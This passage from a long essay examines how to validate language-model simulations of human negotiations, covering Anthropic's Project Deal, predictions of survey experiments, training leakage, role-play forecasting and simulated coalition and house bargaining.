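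The people who judged Hank passed a kind of scope test, since approval rose with the offer. Each of them saw only one offer, so they couldn't have raised their answers just to look consistent. A researcher can give a language model the same test by opening a fresh conversation for every offer. If the simulated neighbour wants the same dollar amount from an offer of $1,000 as from one of $1 million, for the same damage, the model might still be right, because he may only want his costs covered. But if his demand also stays the same when the damage goes from a mailbox to the whole house, the simulation has gone wrong.

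Passing is little evidence that the demands are at the right level. A simulated neighbour could always ask for twice what the real one would, and his demands would still rise and fall in the right cases. Only a criterion test would catch the error, and that needs a real bargain. The experiments on Hank have the same gap, because the owner's prices in the regression came from 100 people who imagined damage to their own property, and nobody paid them or painted anything.

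### Approving a finished deal

People who find it hard to name a price may find it easier to react to a complete proposal. Ratification means showing the parties the simulated agreement and asking whether they accept it. This catches some errors that outsiders and price surveys miss. For example, the owner of the carved mailbox can reject the agreement, showing that the simulation was wrong about him.

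Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to a large trial of this. In December 2025 the company had its Claude models trade belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system without asking anyone for approval.

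The company ran four such markets in parallel for the same people. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants saw the results of all four and answered a survey before learning which one counted. Afterwards they met and exchanged the goods.

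The participants were broadly satisfied. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), their ratings of individual deals were around 4, the midpoint. Most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, and 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The meta-analyses also warn about this kind of stated willingness to pay.

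In different markets, the same broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for a given item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. Yet average fairness ratings were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents won't notice they are losing out. These results also make it harder to validate a simulation by asking people, because they found different prices for the same goods about equally fair.

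There was also no market in which the employees haggled for themselves. One of them ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately, but admits that a human probably wouldn't have bought the same snowboard twice. Even with an accurate model of his taste, Claude made a deal that he would probably have declined.

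### Why acceptance proves so little

Bargaining theory predicts this result. If the only alternative is the old fence, both neighbours should ratify whichever of P, Q and R the simulation returns, since all three leave them better off. In Hank's more extreme case, if he and his neighbour would each settle for $1,000 or more, both should accept any of 998,001 whole-dollar splits of the $1 million.

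A researcher can use decoys to measure how strongly people's acceptance of a design suggests that they would have agreed on it. Suppose designs P, Q and R seem equally likely beforehand, and the neighbours accept 95% of the time when shown the design they would have reached and 90% of the time when shown one of the others. Then their acceptance of Q raises the probability that they would have chosen it from 33% to only about 35%. Without decoys, the 95% acceptance rate would look like strong evidence that the simulation was right.

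Refusals are more informative, but they need interpreting. Chloe might reject a deal about her archive because the terms are bad, because she is annoyed that nobody waited to ask her, or because she now knows that the launch failed. The researcher should ask for her reasons, preferably before she knows the outcome.

A stricter version would let either party reject the proposal and bargain for real, which would take a little time. Rejecting it would then lead to negotiation instead of leaving the old fence in place. A neighbour who expects to get Q by talking has a reason to turn down R, even if she prefers R to no deal. Acceptance would still depend on how well she thinks she would do and how much she dislikes haggling, but she would lose something by being wrong. When the parties reject the proposal and talk, the researcher can compare their real agreement with the simulated one.

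## Does predicting unseen experiments show that a model can predict agreements?

Getting people to bargain for real takes time, but social scientists have already run thousands of experiments on how people respond to messages, offers and dilemmas. Researchers can score a language model's predictions against the results.

There is good evidence that models can predict the results of some experiments they have never seen. Some argue that such a model must have learned something general about how people respond, so its predictions deserve some trust where nobody has run an experiment, as with a bargain that never took place. It is much harder to conclude from this evidence that models can predict bargains, partly because the people in most of these experiments answered on their own.

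### Seventy survey experiments

In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone the same question. If support for a tax averages 54 out of 100 among those who read the message and 50 among those who didn't, the message has a treatment effect of 4 points.

In *Nature* in July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer reported on 70 such experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All used nationally representative samples, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the profile of an invented participant (age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook) together with the message and the question. They repeated this for many profiles, with and without the message, and subtracted one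 average answer from the other, as they would with answers from people.

The predicted effects were strongly correlated with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that preceded the article, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that predicted and real effects rise and fall in perfect proportion. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study, said that combining GPT-4's predictions with the volunteers' forecasts worked better than using either alone.

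To check whether GPT-4 did well by recalling published results, the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the time its training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper and remained high in the *Nature* version, which simple recall can't explain.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, an error that correlation doesn't measure. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the study.

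The doubling hardly matters to someone choosing which of three messages to test first. But in a simulated bargain, exaggerating how much an apology raises a neighbour's offer can produce a deal he would turn down, just as overstating his willingness to pay can.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many interventions at once. These had 606 effects, about 40 per study, compared with fewer than seven in the main archive. The correlations were lower, but again comparable to those of pooled forecasters, this time experts. This may be because it's easier to tell a strong message on one topic from a weak message on another than to rank dozens of messages on the same topic. Simulating a bargain looks more like ranking messages on the same topic, because the offers all concern the same fence.

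Accuracy also depends on whose behaviour the model predicts. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions were somewhat better for white and Republican samples. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which reviews related work, describes another test in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments. GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and studies outside the West.

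### Effects that people didn't show

The results are less favorable under a different scoring method. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) replaced the participants in 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4. A later version of the paper covers 156 studies and more than one model. They counted an original finding as reproduced if the simulated effect was in the same direction and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large.

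*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by this standard, the best model reproduced 81% of the main effects. That is impressive, given that published experiments often fail to replicate with people. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in the human studies.

If 60 of 100 possible effects are real, a simulation with those two rates would report about 49 of them and about 33 of the other 40. About 60% of its 82 positive results would be correct, but 60% of the effects were real to begin with, so a positive result would not make an effect any more likely to be real. This reading is pessimistic because the two figures are maxima and may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Still, the 81% cannot be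 properly interpreted without the false positive rate.

Cui and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.5 between simulated and human effect sizes. The two studies used different experiments, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap between their results suggests that a high score on one archive may not carry over to another. The share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

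Simulated people tend to be too alike, which is one source of spurious and inflated effects. Researchers often report an effect as the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. A difference of 5 points with a standard deviation of 20 gives an effect of 0.25. If the simulation reproduces the 5-point difference but halves the standard deviation, the effect doubles to 0.5 and is more likely to be statistically significant.

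A narrow spread would also distort a simulated bargain. Suppose real owners' minimum prices for a tree are spread evenly between $100 and $900, while simulated owners' minimums all fall between $400 and $600. Every simulated owner would accept $650, but nearly a third of real owners would refuse. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, found a similar problem in opinion surveys. Synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal, and they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. A simulated pensioner and a simulated student could therefore disagree in a negotiation mostly because of how the model portrays pensioners and students.

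Models do even worse on interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions in the work of Cui and colleagues. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), a study of published findings about media, simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects and 6 of 22 interactions. The paper attributes this gap partly to statistics, because interactions need larger samples to detect and also replicate less often with people.

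In bargaining, though, the effect of one factor often depends on another. A generous first offer may win over a neighbour who trusts the person making it, but lead a suspicious neighbour to think something is wrong with the fence. A model that correctly predicts the average response to generosity could still be wrong about both neighbours.

### Training a model on experiments

GPT-4 learned from general text. Other researchers have fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on people's recorded choices in experiments.

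The best-known result comes from Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025. Its training set, Psych-101, contains over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich, the research centre where Binz works. The tasks include gambles, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants and whole experiments that they had kept out of the training set. They concluded that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

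Centaur is claimed to predict human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language, which covers almost anything, including two neighbours bargaining over a fence. Hullman and colleagues criticise generalising from a sample of scenarios to a very broad claim, and they cite Centaur as one of the more ambitious cases. Nobody has a list of all experiments expressible in natural language, so nobody can say how well any set of held-out experiments represents them.

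How the model makes its predictions also matters. In many psychology experiments, a person makes a long series of choices, and a model can predict each one from that person's real earlier choices. If it gets the fifth choice wrong, it is still given the real fifth choice before predicting the sixth. A simulated negotiation has no such corrections, because the model must continue from whatever its bargainers have already said. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which Centaur continued from its own earlier answers, and that test is more relevant to simulating agreements.

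In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from a larger group, 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies entirely absent from the fine-tuning data, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that training on some experiments helps a model predict others. But the improvement is relative, so a model that started far from the human distribution could still be far from it.

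"Unseen" can mean several things in such tests, and a good score at one level doesn't guarantee a good score at the next.

| What the model has not seen | Example with the neighbours |
|---|---|
| New people in a familiar experiment | More pairs choose between designs P, Q and R |
| A new condition in a familiar experiment | Pairs choose between the same designs with a deadline |
| A new experiment | Pairs divide the cost of a shared drain |
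| A situation in which nobody can run an experiment | A present-day council bargains with the residents of 2200 |

The held-out tests of Centaur and of Kolluri and colleagues extend only to new experiments. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, went further and forecast play in newly designed games. No score exists for the last row of the table.

### Training leakage

A test on unseen experiments is only as reliable as the claim that the model was not trained on them. Training leakage occurs when the model's training text includes test material or its results.

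Suppose a researcher tests a model on 50 past negotiations. The model's training text described 40 of them, and the model predicts all 40 correctly. It predicts only 5 of the other 10 correctly. Its score is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but on new negotiations it will be right only half the time.

Hullman and colleagues explain the problem using a framework by Ludwig and colleagues (2025), who ask when a researcher may simply substitute a model's answers for human ones. Their first condition is no training leakage. The researcher wants the average error on the tested cases to be a fair estimate of the average error on all the cases of interest. If the tested cases were more likely than the others to appear in the training text, their average error will be too low. Without restrictions on how the researcher picks the tests, the condition therefore covers every case in the population, including the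 untested ones.

Simulated agreements are especially vulnerable to this problem. The bargains for which researchers have results, such as treaties, strikes and classroom exercises, have often been written about, so the model's training data may include the test cases. The data cannot include the outcome of the hypothetical bargain, because that bargain never took place.

Researchers can avoid the condition when they can list the whole population. They might define 1,000 versions of the fence problem by varying the costs, the deadline and who speaks first, then draw 50 at random and have people play them. If the model has memorised a tenth of the 1,000, it will have memorised about a tenth of the sample too, so its score will still be a fair estimate for the full list. But this requires that every case on the list could have been drawn and played, so the list can't include cases involving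 the residents of 2200.

Otherwise, the researcher has to know what the model was trained on. Companies that make the largest models usually publish a cutoff date for the training data but not the data, so the researcher can use a model with open training data, train one, or test only on material from after the cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues used the cutoff. Their archive becomes less useful for this over time, because a newer model may well have been trained on the studies and results that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Such checks are also rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Anthis and colleagues of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, in which only one study, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared a model's predictions with people's predictions on new scenarios.

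### Small errors in the wrong places

Even with no leakage, a low average error isn't enough. Ludwig and colleagues' second condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more dog owners would pay for a fence than other people would. The true averages are $600 and $500, and a model predicts $620 and $480. Neither prediction is off by more than 4%, and the errors average out to zero if the groups are the same size. But the predicted difference is $140, which is 40% higher than the true difference of $100.

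In general, let Z be 1 for dog owners and 0 for everyone else, and let ε be the model's error, its prediction minus the true answer. When the researcher uses the model's answers to estimate the difference between the groups, the bias is

Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Cov(Z, ε) measures how much the error varies with Z, and Var(Z) is the variance of Z. In this example the covariance is 10 and the variance is 0.25, so the bias is 10/0.25, or $40. The bias would be zero if the model's average error were the same for both groups, even if that error were large.

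Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which predicted labels were 90% accurate. But a regression that used those labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This is a problem for simulated agreements because bargaining depends on differences, such as the gap between what one party will pay and what the other will accept.

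### Validating in one setting and simulating in another

Researchers disagree about what a good test score justifies. Hullman and colleagues call it "validate-then-simulate" when researchers check a model against human results in one setting and then rely on it in another.

According to Hullman and colleagues, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) suggest that evidence that simulated and human subjects are interchangeable in one context may be enough to justify simulating subjects in contexts where human results are difficult or impossible to get. Their examples include people who are hard to reach, questionnaires too long for anyone to finish, past or future attitudes, and versions of the Stanford Prison experiment with new levels of ethical risk. *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (2026) likewise proposes using models to speculate about experiments that nobody can conduct.

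Success at predicting unseen experiments is arguably some evidence that a model can predict agreements. All experimental research extrapolates, and psychologists routinely apply findings from one group of volunteers to people who never took part. If a model has predicted a wide range of experiments, it would be odd to give its forecast of a similar one no weight. Where human results can't exist, the only alternative to extrapolating is intuition, which no one has validated either.

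Hullman and colleagues object to treating the result as confirmation of a claim about people. If a model resembles people in one setting, there is no statistical guarantee that it will in the next, and a researcher who could show that the model's errors don't affect the estimate would already know enough about people to do without the model. They also warn that models don't generalise the way people do. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, but a model may be unable to recognise a metaphor even if it can define the term. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts which fence a person prefers might predict poorly when that person will walk out.

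The two sides are closer than this suggests. Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploration, to help researchers choose which study to run with people. They also support correcting a model with human results from the same kind of case. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* favours this approach over replacing human subjects.

For agreements, the answer depends on whether anyone could check the simulation against real people. A simulation of neighbours who stayed at home can be exploratory in Hullman and colleagues' sense, because a researcher can find similar neighbours and have them bargain. No one can run a study with the residents of 2200, so a simulated result offered as exploration will tend to become the conclusion. Hullman and colleagues have the better argument here, because mistakes would be hardest to discover in the cases where Kozlowski and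 Evans most want to use simulation.

### From separate answers to a joint outcome

A model might still fail to predict agreements even if none of these problems arose and it could perfectly predict the proportion of people who would give each answer to any question.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that 60% of people in the first neighbour's position would accept design Q, and that 60% in the second's would too. If the two answers are unrelated, both neighbours accept in 36% of pairs. If neighbours tend to like the same things, the figure could be as high as 60%, and if they tend to want opposite things, as low as 20%. The two predictions are consistent with all of these figures, and an experiment that questions people separately can't show which is right because it doesn't record which answers occur together.

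A simulation can also predict averages accurately but get individual bargains wrong. If each simulated answer is typically $200 off, and the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average of 1,000 answers will typically be only about $6 off. A bargain between two neighbours involves only two people, so the errors may not cancel out. Suppose one would sell a strip of land for $1,000 or more and the other would pay up to $1,050, so a deal is possible. If a simulation puts the seller's minimum 4% too high, at $1,040, and the buyer's maximum 4% too low, at $1,008, it will wrongly predict that no deal is possible.

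Real bargaining adds another difficulty, because each party responds to what the other has just done. If the simulated seller opens with a threat that the real one would never have made, the simulated buyer responds to that threat. Even a perfect model of the buyer is then predicting his behaviour in a conversation that would not have happened. If each move in a ten-move negotiation has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the whole simulation has only about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. Some mistakes will be harmless, since different conversations can lead to the same deal, but a single bad one can end the talks, as it did in Ali's three-party games.

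Some direct evidence supports this. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 language models on nine laboratory experiments about business operations. The strongest models reproduced most of the original findings, and Qwen-72B, one of the best, reproduced seven of nine. Experiments with a single decision-maker, such as a shopkeeper choosing how much stock to order, were easier to reproduce than those in which several people interacted. Even the strongest models failed to reproduce some of the interactive experiments.

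In one of the hard experiments, by Croson and Donohue, four players each run one stage of a supply chain. Each player's orders become the demand that the next one has to meet, so one player's overreaction spreads along the chain. A simulation has to predict how the players react to one another as well as their individual habits. The interactive experiments were harder to predict, as one would expect if skill at predicting individuals doesn't fully carry over to groups. But nine experiments are too few to establish this, the interactive ones may have been harder for other reasons, and newer models may do better.

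Predictions of individual answers can supply some of the inputs to a simulated bargain, such as how much one neighbour would pay for a taller fence. But a test of the simulation has to score its prediction of the deal that two people reach together. Fifty pairs of neighbours provide only fifty results for that test, however many questions each person has answered alone.

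## How well do simulated negotiations match real ones?

A held-out negotiation test uses real negotiations that have already ended. The researcher hides the outcome and writes each party a brief containing only what that party knew beforehand. The simulated parties negotiate from these briefs, and the researcher compares their results with the real ones.

The four things to compare are whether the parties made a deal, its terms, how it divided the gains, and how they reached it. For the two neighbours, these are whether they replace the fence, which design they choose, how much better off each is, and who gives way and when.

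A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose 40 of 50 real pairs reach a deal, and so do 40 of the 50 simulated pairs. The totals match, but if the ten simulated failures are all pairs who really agreed, the simulation is wrong about 20 of the 50 pairs. A simulation can also correctly predict that two neighbours will choose Q but be wrong about how they will split the bill.

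Researchers can take the real talks from history or from a laboratory. Historical negotiations have real stakes, but each happened only once, and a language model may have read how it ended. Laboratory bargains are easy to repeat and keep secret, though the participants usually play for a few dollars. (Groups that deliberate without having to strike a deal need a different test, based on how their opinions change.)

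### Students in the roles of nurses and steelmakers

Forecasters ran tests like this long before language models, using people as the simulators. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. Some people read about a conflict and judged how it would end. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, did the same using their professional knowledge. Others, mostly university students, acted out the conflict in groups.

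One conflict was a strike by nurses, whose management had offered them a much smaller raise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read a description of their role and then a shared description of the dispute before negotiating. If they had no agreement after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end they picked the closest match to their result from a list of three options. A principal negotiator in the real dispute told Green that the description of the dispute was fair and accurate.

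Of the 22 groups, 18 matched the real agreement. Two of those 18 were made up of experienced negotiators and mediators, who were still arguing after an hour and a half. Green asked them what would have happened if they had continued, and both groups picked the real outcome. They predicted an agreement without reaching one, but excluding them still leaves 16 matches out of 20.

The percentages of correct forecasts for all six conflicts were:

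| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists protesting about government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's plan for a new sales channel | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company and the users of its drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
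| The nurses' strike | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The role-players beat chance and unaided judgement in every conflict, and beat the game theorists in all but one. In that conflict, about a drug called Panalba, the role-players all played members of the company's board and nobody played the consumers, so they were predicting what the company would do rather than what the two sides would have agreed. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) looked only at the conflicts in which people with opposing roles interacted. In those, the game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, and the role-players were right 61% of the time. Armstrong was not a neutral commentator, since much of the role-play data came from his own earlier work, but his figures follow directly from Green's.

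Later studies added a few conflicts and got similar results. Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) used eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-players were right in 62% of 105 forecasts, game theorists in 31% of 102, and students using unaided judgement in 32% of 357. In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, neither conflict experts nor novices did much better than guessing when they relied on unaided judgement.

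The most useful comparison for simulated agreements is between acting out a conflict and thinking it through. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to put themselves in each party's shoes and predict the decision without negotiating. Thinking about the roles improved accuracy only slightly, while groups of novices who played the roles were right 60% of the time across nine conflicts.

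The prompt in Chloe's case has a single model imagine everyone's position, which looks like role thinking. Persona agents that exchange offers look more like role-playing. This similarity is a reason to try the more elaborate simulation, but it isn't evidence that it works. The role-players were people, and they may have reacted to one another as the real parties did simply because they were human.

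A 60% success rate also means that four in ten forecasts are wrong, even with a short list of possible answers. Nine conflicts are a small sample of all conflicts, no matter how many groups act out each one. Nobody can reuse the six conflicts from 2002 as a clean test of a language model, because Green put the descriptions online and published the results, so both may be in the model's training text.

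### Beating a simple average

Political scientists built a larger test from European Union legislation. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues interviewed experts about disputed issues in legislative proposals. For each issue, the experts placed the national governments, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, estimated how much each cared about the issue, and placed the final decision on the same scale. Researchers could then enter the positions into different bargaining models and measure how far each model's forecast was from the decision.

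One of the simplest models averages the parties' positions, giving more weight to parties that are powerful and care a lot about the issue. If three parties stand at 0, 40 and 100 and the middle one has twice the weight of each of the others, the forecast is (0 + 2 × 40 + 100) / 4, or 45. If the law ends up at 50, the error is 5. Simple compromise models like this held up well against more elaborate ones, including models based on the formal voting procedure. A language model that simulates days of talks should therefore have to predict better than the average, not just better than chance.

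Coalition governments offer a similar test, because parties publish manifestos before an election and a written agreement after the talks. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) used six European coalitions formed between 2011 and 2013. For every statement in a party's manifesto, the simulation predicted whether the coalition agreement would include it fully, partly or not at all. Of the 1,500 statements in the manifesto of Fine Gael, an Irish party, the 2011 agreement with Labour fully included 332, partly included 710 and left out 458.

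Two agents, one for each party, discussed a statement for up to three rounds. They could support it, oppose it, reword it, or accept one of the other side's statements in exchange. As a baseline, Moghimifar and colleagues had the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo, label each statement without negotiation.

They scored both methods with macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each of the three labels, then averages the three scores. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would get roughly 30. Averaged over the 12 parties, the negotiating agents scored 46.5 and the baseline, which involved no negotiation, scored 45.7, so negotiating added only 0.8 points. The agents did better than the baseline for seven parties and worse for five.

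Even that small advantage is doubtful. The negotiating agents received feedback based on their accuracy against the real outcomes, so the outcomes were not properly held out. GPT-4 produced the answer key by comparing manifestos with agreements, and no human annotators checked it. All the coalitions had formed years before the models were trained. Because every pair of parties in the test had reached an agreement, the test couldn't show whether the agents would recognise talks that were going to fail. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so a current model might gain more from negotiating, but showing this would require a cleaner test.

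Simulated negotiations could be compared with those in European Parliament committees. In *Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems as a Tool*, a 2025 conference abstract, Arnold, Cross and colleagues plan to give agents a document from the start of a committee's talks and simulate rounds of negotiation and voting until the agents produce a final text. Live streams and position briefings record what the real committees did, so the researchers could check how the negotiation unfolded as well as its final terms. The abstract reports no results. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) simulates the votes of individual members, which is easier in one respect because the bargaining over a text is usually finished by the time they vote on it.

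*Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates coalition talks in Belgium, tries to make its negotiators more partisan. It argues that language models are poor stand-ins for politicians because developers train them to be neutral and agreeable. Each agent therefore gets further training on its party's commitments and can look things up in the party's manifesto. Only a comparison with real coalitions can show whether more partisan agents also reach more realistic agreements.

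### Haggling over a house

Laboratory bargains let researchers compare prices directly. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used an experiment in which people negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer was told privately that the house was worth $235,000 to them, and the seller that it was worth $225,000. Any price between those two values, a range called the zone of possible agreement, leaves both better off.

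The researchers gave similar instructions to four OpenAI models and had each one bargain against itself 100 times. The median results in written conversation were:

| Bargainers | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $3,500 | $6,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $1,300 | $8,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
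| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

People split the gains equally, which is also the Nash solution here because 5,000 × 5,000 is the largest possible product of the two sides' gains. Two of the models typically gave the seller none of the gains. All four models would have passed a test that only checked whether the final price fell inside the zone.

To study the path, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

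y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here *y* is the offer on turn *x*. The tanh function has the shape of a flattened S, so it can describe someone who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. The anchor, *d*, is the price around which the offers are centred, *b* is half the total distance the bargainer moves, *a* is the speed of the movement and *c* affects when it happens. People's anchors were close to the middle of the zone, at about $230,000. Every model's buyer was anchored at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The sellers often revealed their minimum early, despite instructions to keep it private.

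The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. Shah and colleagues measure rigidity as the share of turns outside the steep part, which is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T) for a negotiation of *T* turns. Rigidity was 0.64 for human buyers, who made most of their concessions in about a third of the conversation. It was 0.008 for the GPT-4.1-mini buyer, which conceded steadily from start to finish.

The models also responded oddly to bargaining power. In six further versions, the researchers changed the parties' outside options and how rushed they were. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a higher price than a desperate one. With a description of the house in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in both cases, while o4-mini's median price was lower for the strong seller ($226,300) than for the weak one ($235,000). When the researchers removed the description, o4-mini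 settled at $225,000 in both cases. No people bargained under these versions, so the results show only that the models departed from bargaining theory, which people might not have followed perfectly either.

Two models bargaining with each other can also reach a deal after a move that a person would punish. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a negotiation in which the buyer (GPT-4o-mini) offered $350, and the seller (Gemini 1.5 Pro) refused and asked for $375. The buyer then lowered its offer, and they still made a deal. A human seller might well have walked away.

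All four models in the house experiment were small and came from one company, and the strongest current systems may do better. The experiment therefore can't establish Shah and colleagues' claim that the ability to negotiate does not improve with better models.

### The same gains by different trades

A close match on total gains can be misleading too. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while the other colours had a different private value for each player, between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine per game, and the other two said whether they would accept. Players kept the increase in their chips' value as real money.

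The researchers then replayed the 144 human games with the same starting chips and values, using groups of only GPT-4o agents or only Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. A third kind of group used Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that estimate how much the other players value their chips and update those estimates after every trade or refusal.

Qian and colleagues measured the players' combined gain as a share of the largest gain possible without leaving anyone worse off. Of the two language models, only GPT-4o matched people, capturing 62% in games with three colours, compared with people's 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, with 42% to 45% depending on the number of colours, and the Bayesian agents did best, with 74% to 80%.

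GPT-4o reached its results by bargaining differently from people. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often rejected their offers. The language models made generous offers, sometimes five chips for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would lose them money. The other agents usually accepted. The models also tended to trade away chips early that they could have used for better deals later.

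Such different conduct can produce the same total because green chips are worth the same to both players. Suppose Ann values a blue chip at $0.20, Ben values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If Ben buys five blue chips for five green ones, Ann gains $1.50 and Ben gains $2.00. If he overpays with eight green chips, she gains $3.00 and he gains $0.50. The total is $3.50 both times. The surplus therefore shows whether the blue chips reached the person who values them most, but not how Ann and Ben divided the gain.

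Often the only question about a simulated agreement is who profits. A simulation of Hank and his neighbour could get the total right by letting Hank take the $1 million, but be wrong about the neighbour's share by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Similarly, according to *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues found that language models bargaining in supply chains behaved much like people but were more inclined to agree, which raised efficiency and made the results less equal. Models are not always too agreeable, however, so researchers can't simply assume this bias and correct for it.

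### Five agents who never agree

In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) ran simulated negotiations in which almost nobody agreed to anything. He distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people would plausibly do, including conceding too late and settling for a poor deal. Simulating an agreement requires a sampler, but most negotiation benchmarks reward solvers. For example, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds some of its games from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise, but it scores a method by how much it adds to the players' total payoff. An agent could score well by finding deals that the people in the exercise would never have reached.

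Andric models the negotiations on an American practice in which a government agency invites the affected parties to negotiate a regulation before adopting it. In the first scenario, a financial authority meets two banks, a trade association and a public interest group to discuss limits on trading. In the second, the industry presents a united front. In the third, an electricity regulator and four groups of users and suppliers negotiate over whose power to cut first in an emergency.

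Each negotiation lasts up to 15 turns. On each turn, one of the five agents reads the last five turns of the discussion and its private brief, which lists its goals and red lines. It then chooses to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave, and gives a short reason. The agents all know that the authority will decide any unresolved issues after the last turn. A simple program uses the agents' choices to label the outcome. It records a compromise if at least two parties keep making concessions near the end, and a consensus if nearly everyone supports the proposal. Otherwise, it records a decision by the authority, which means there was no agreement.

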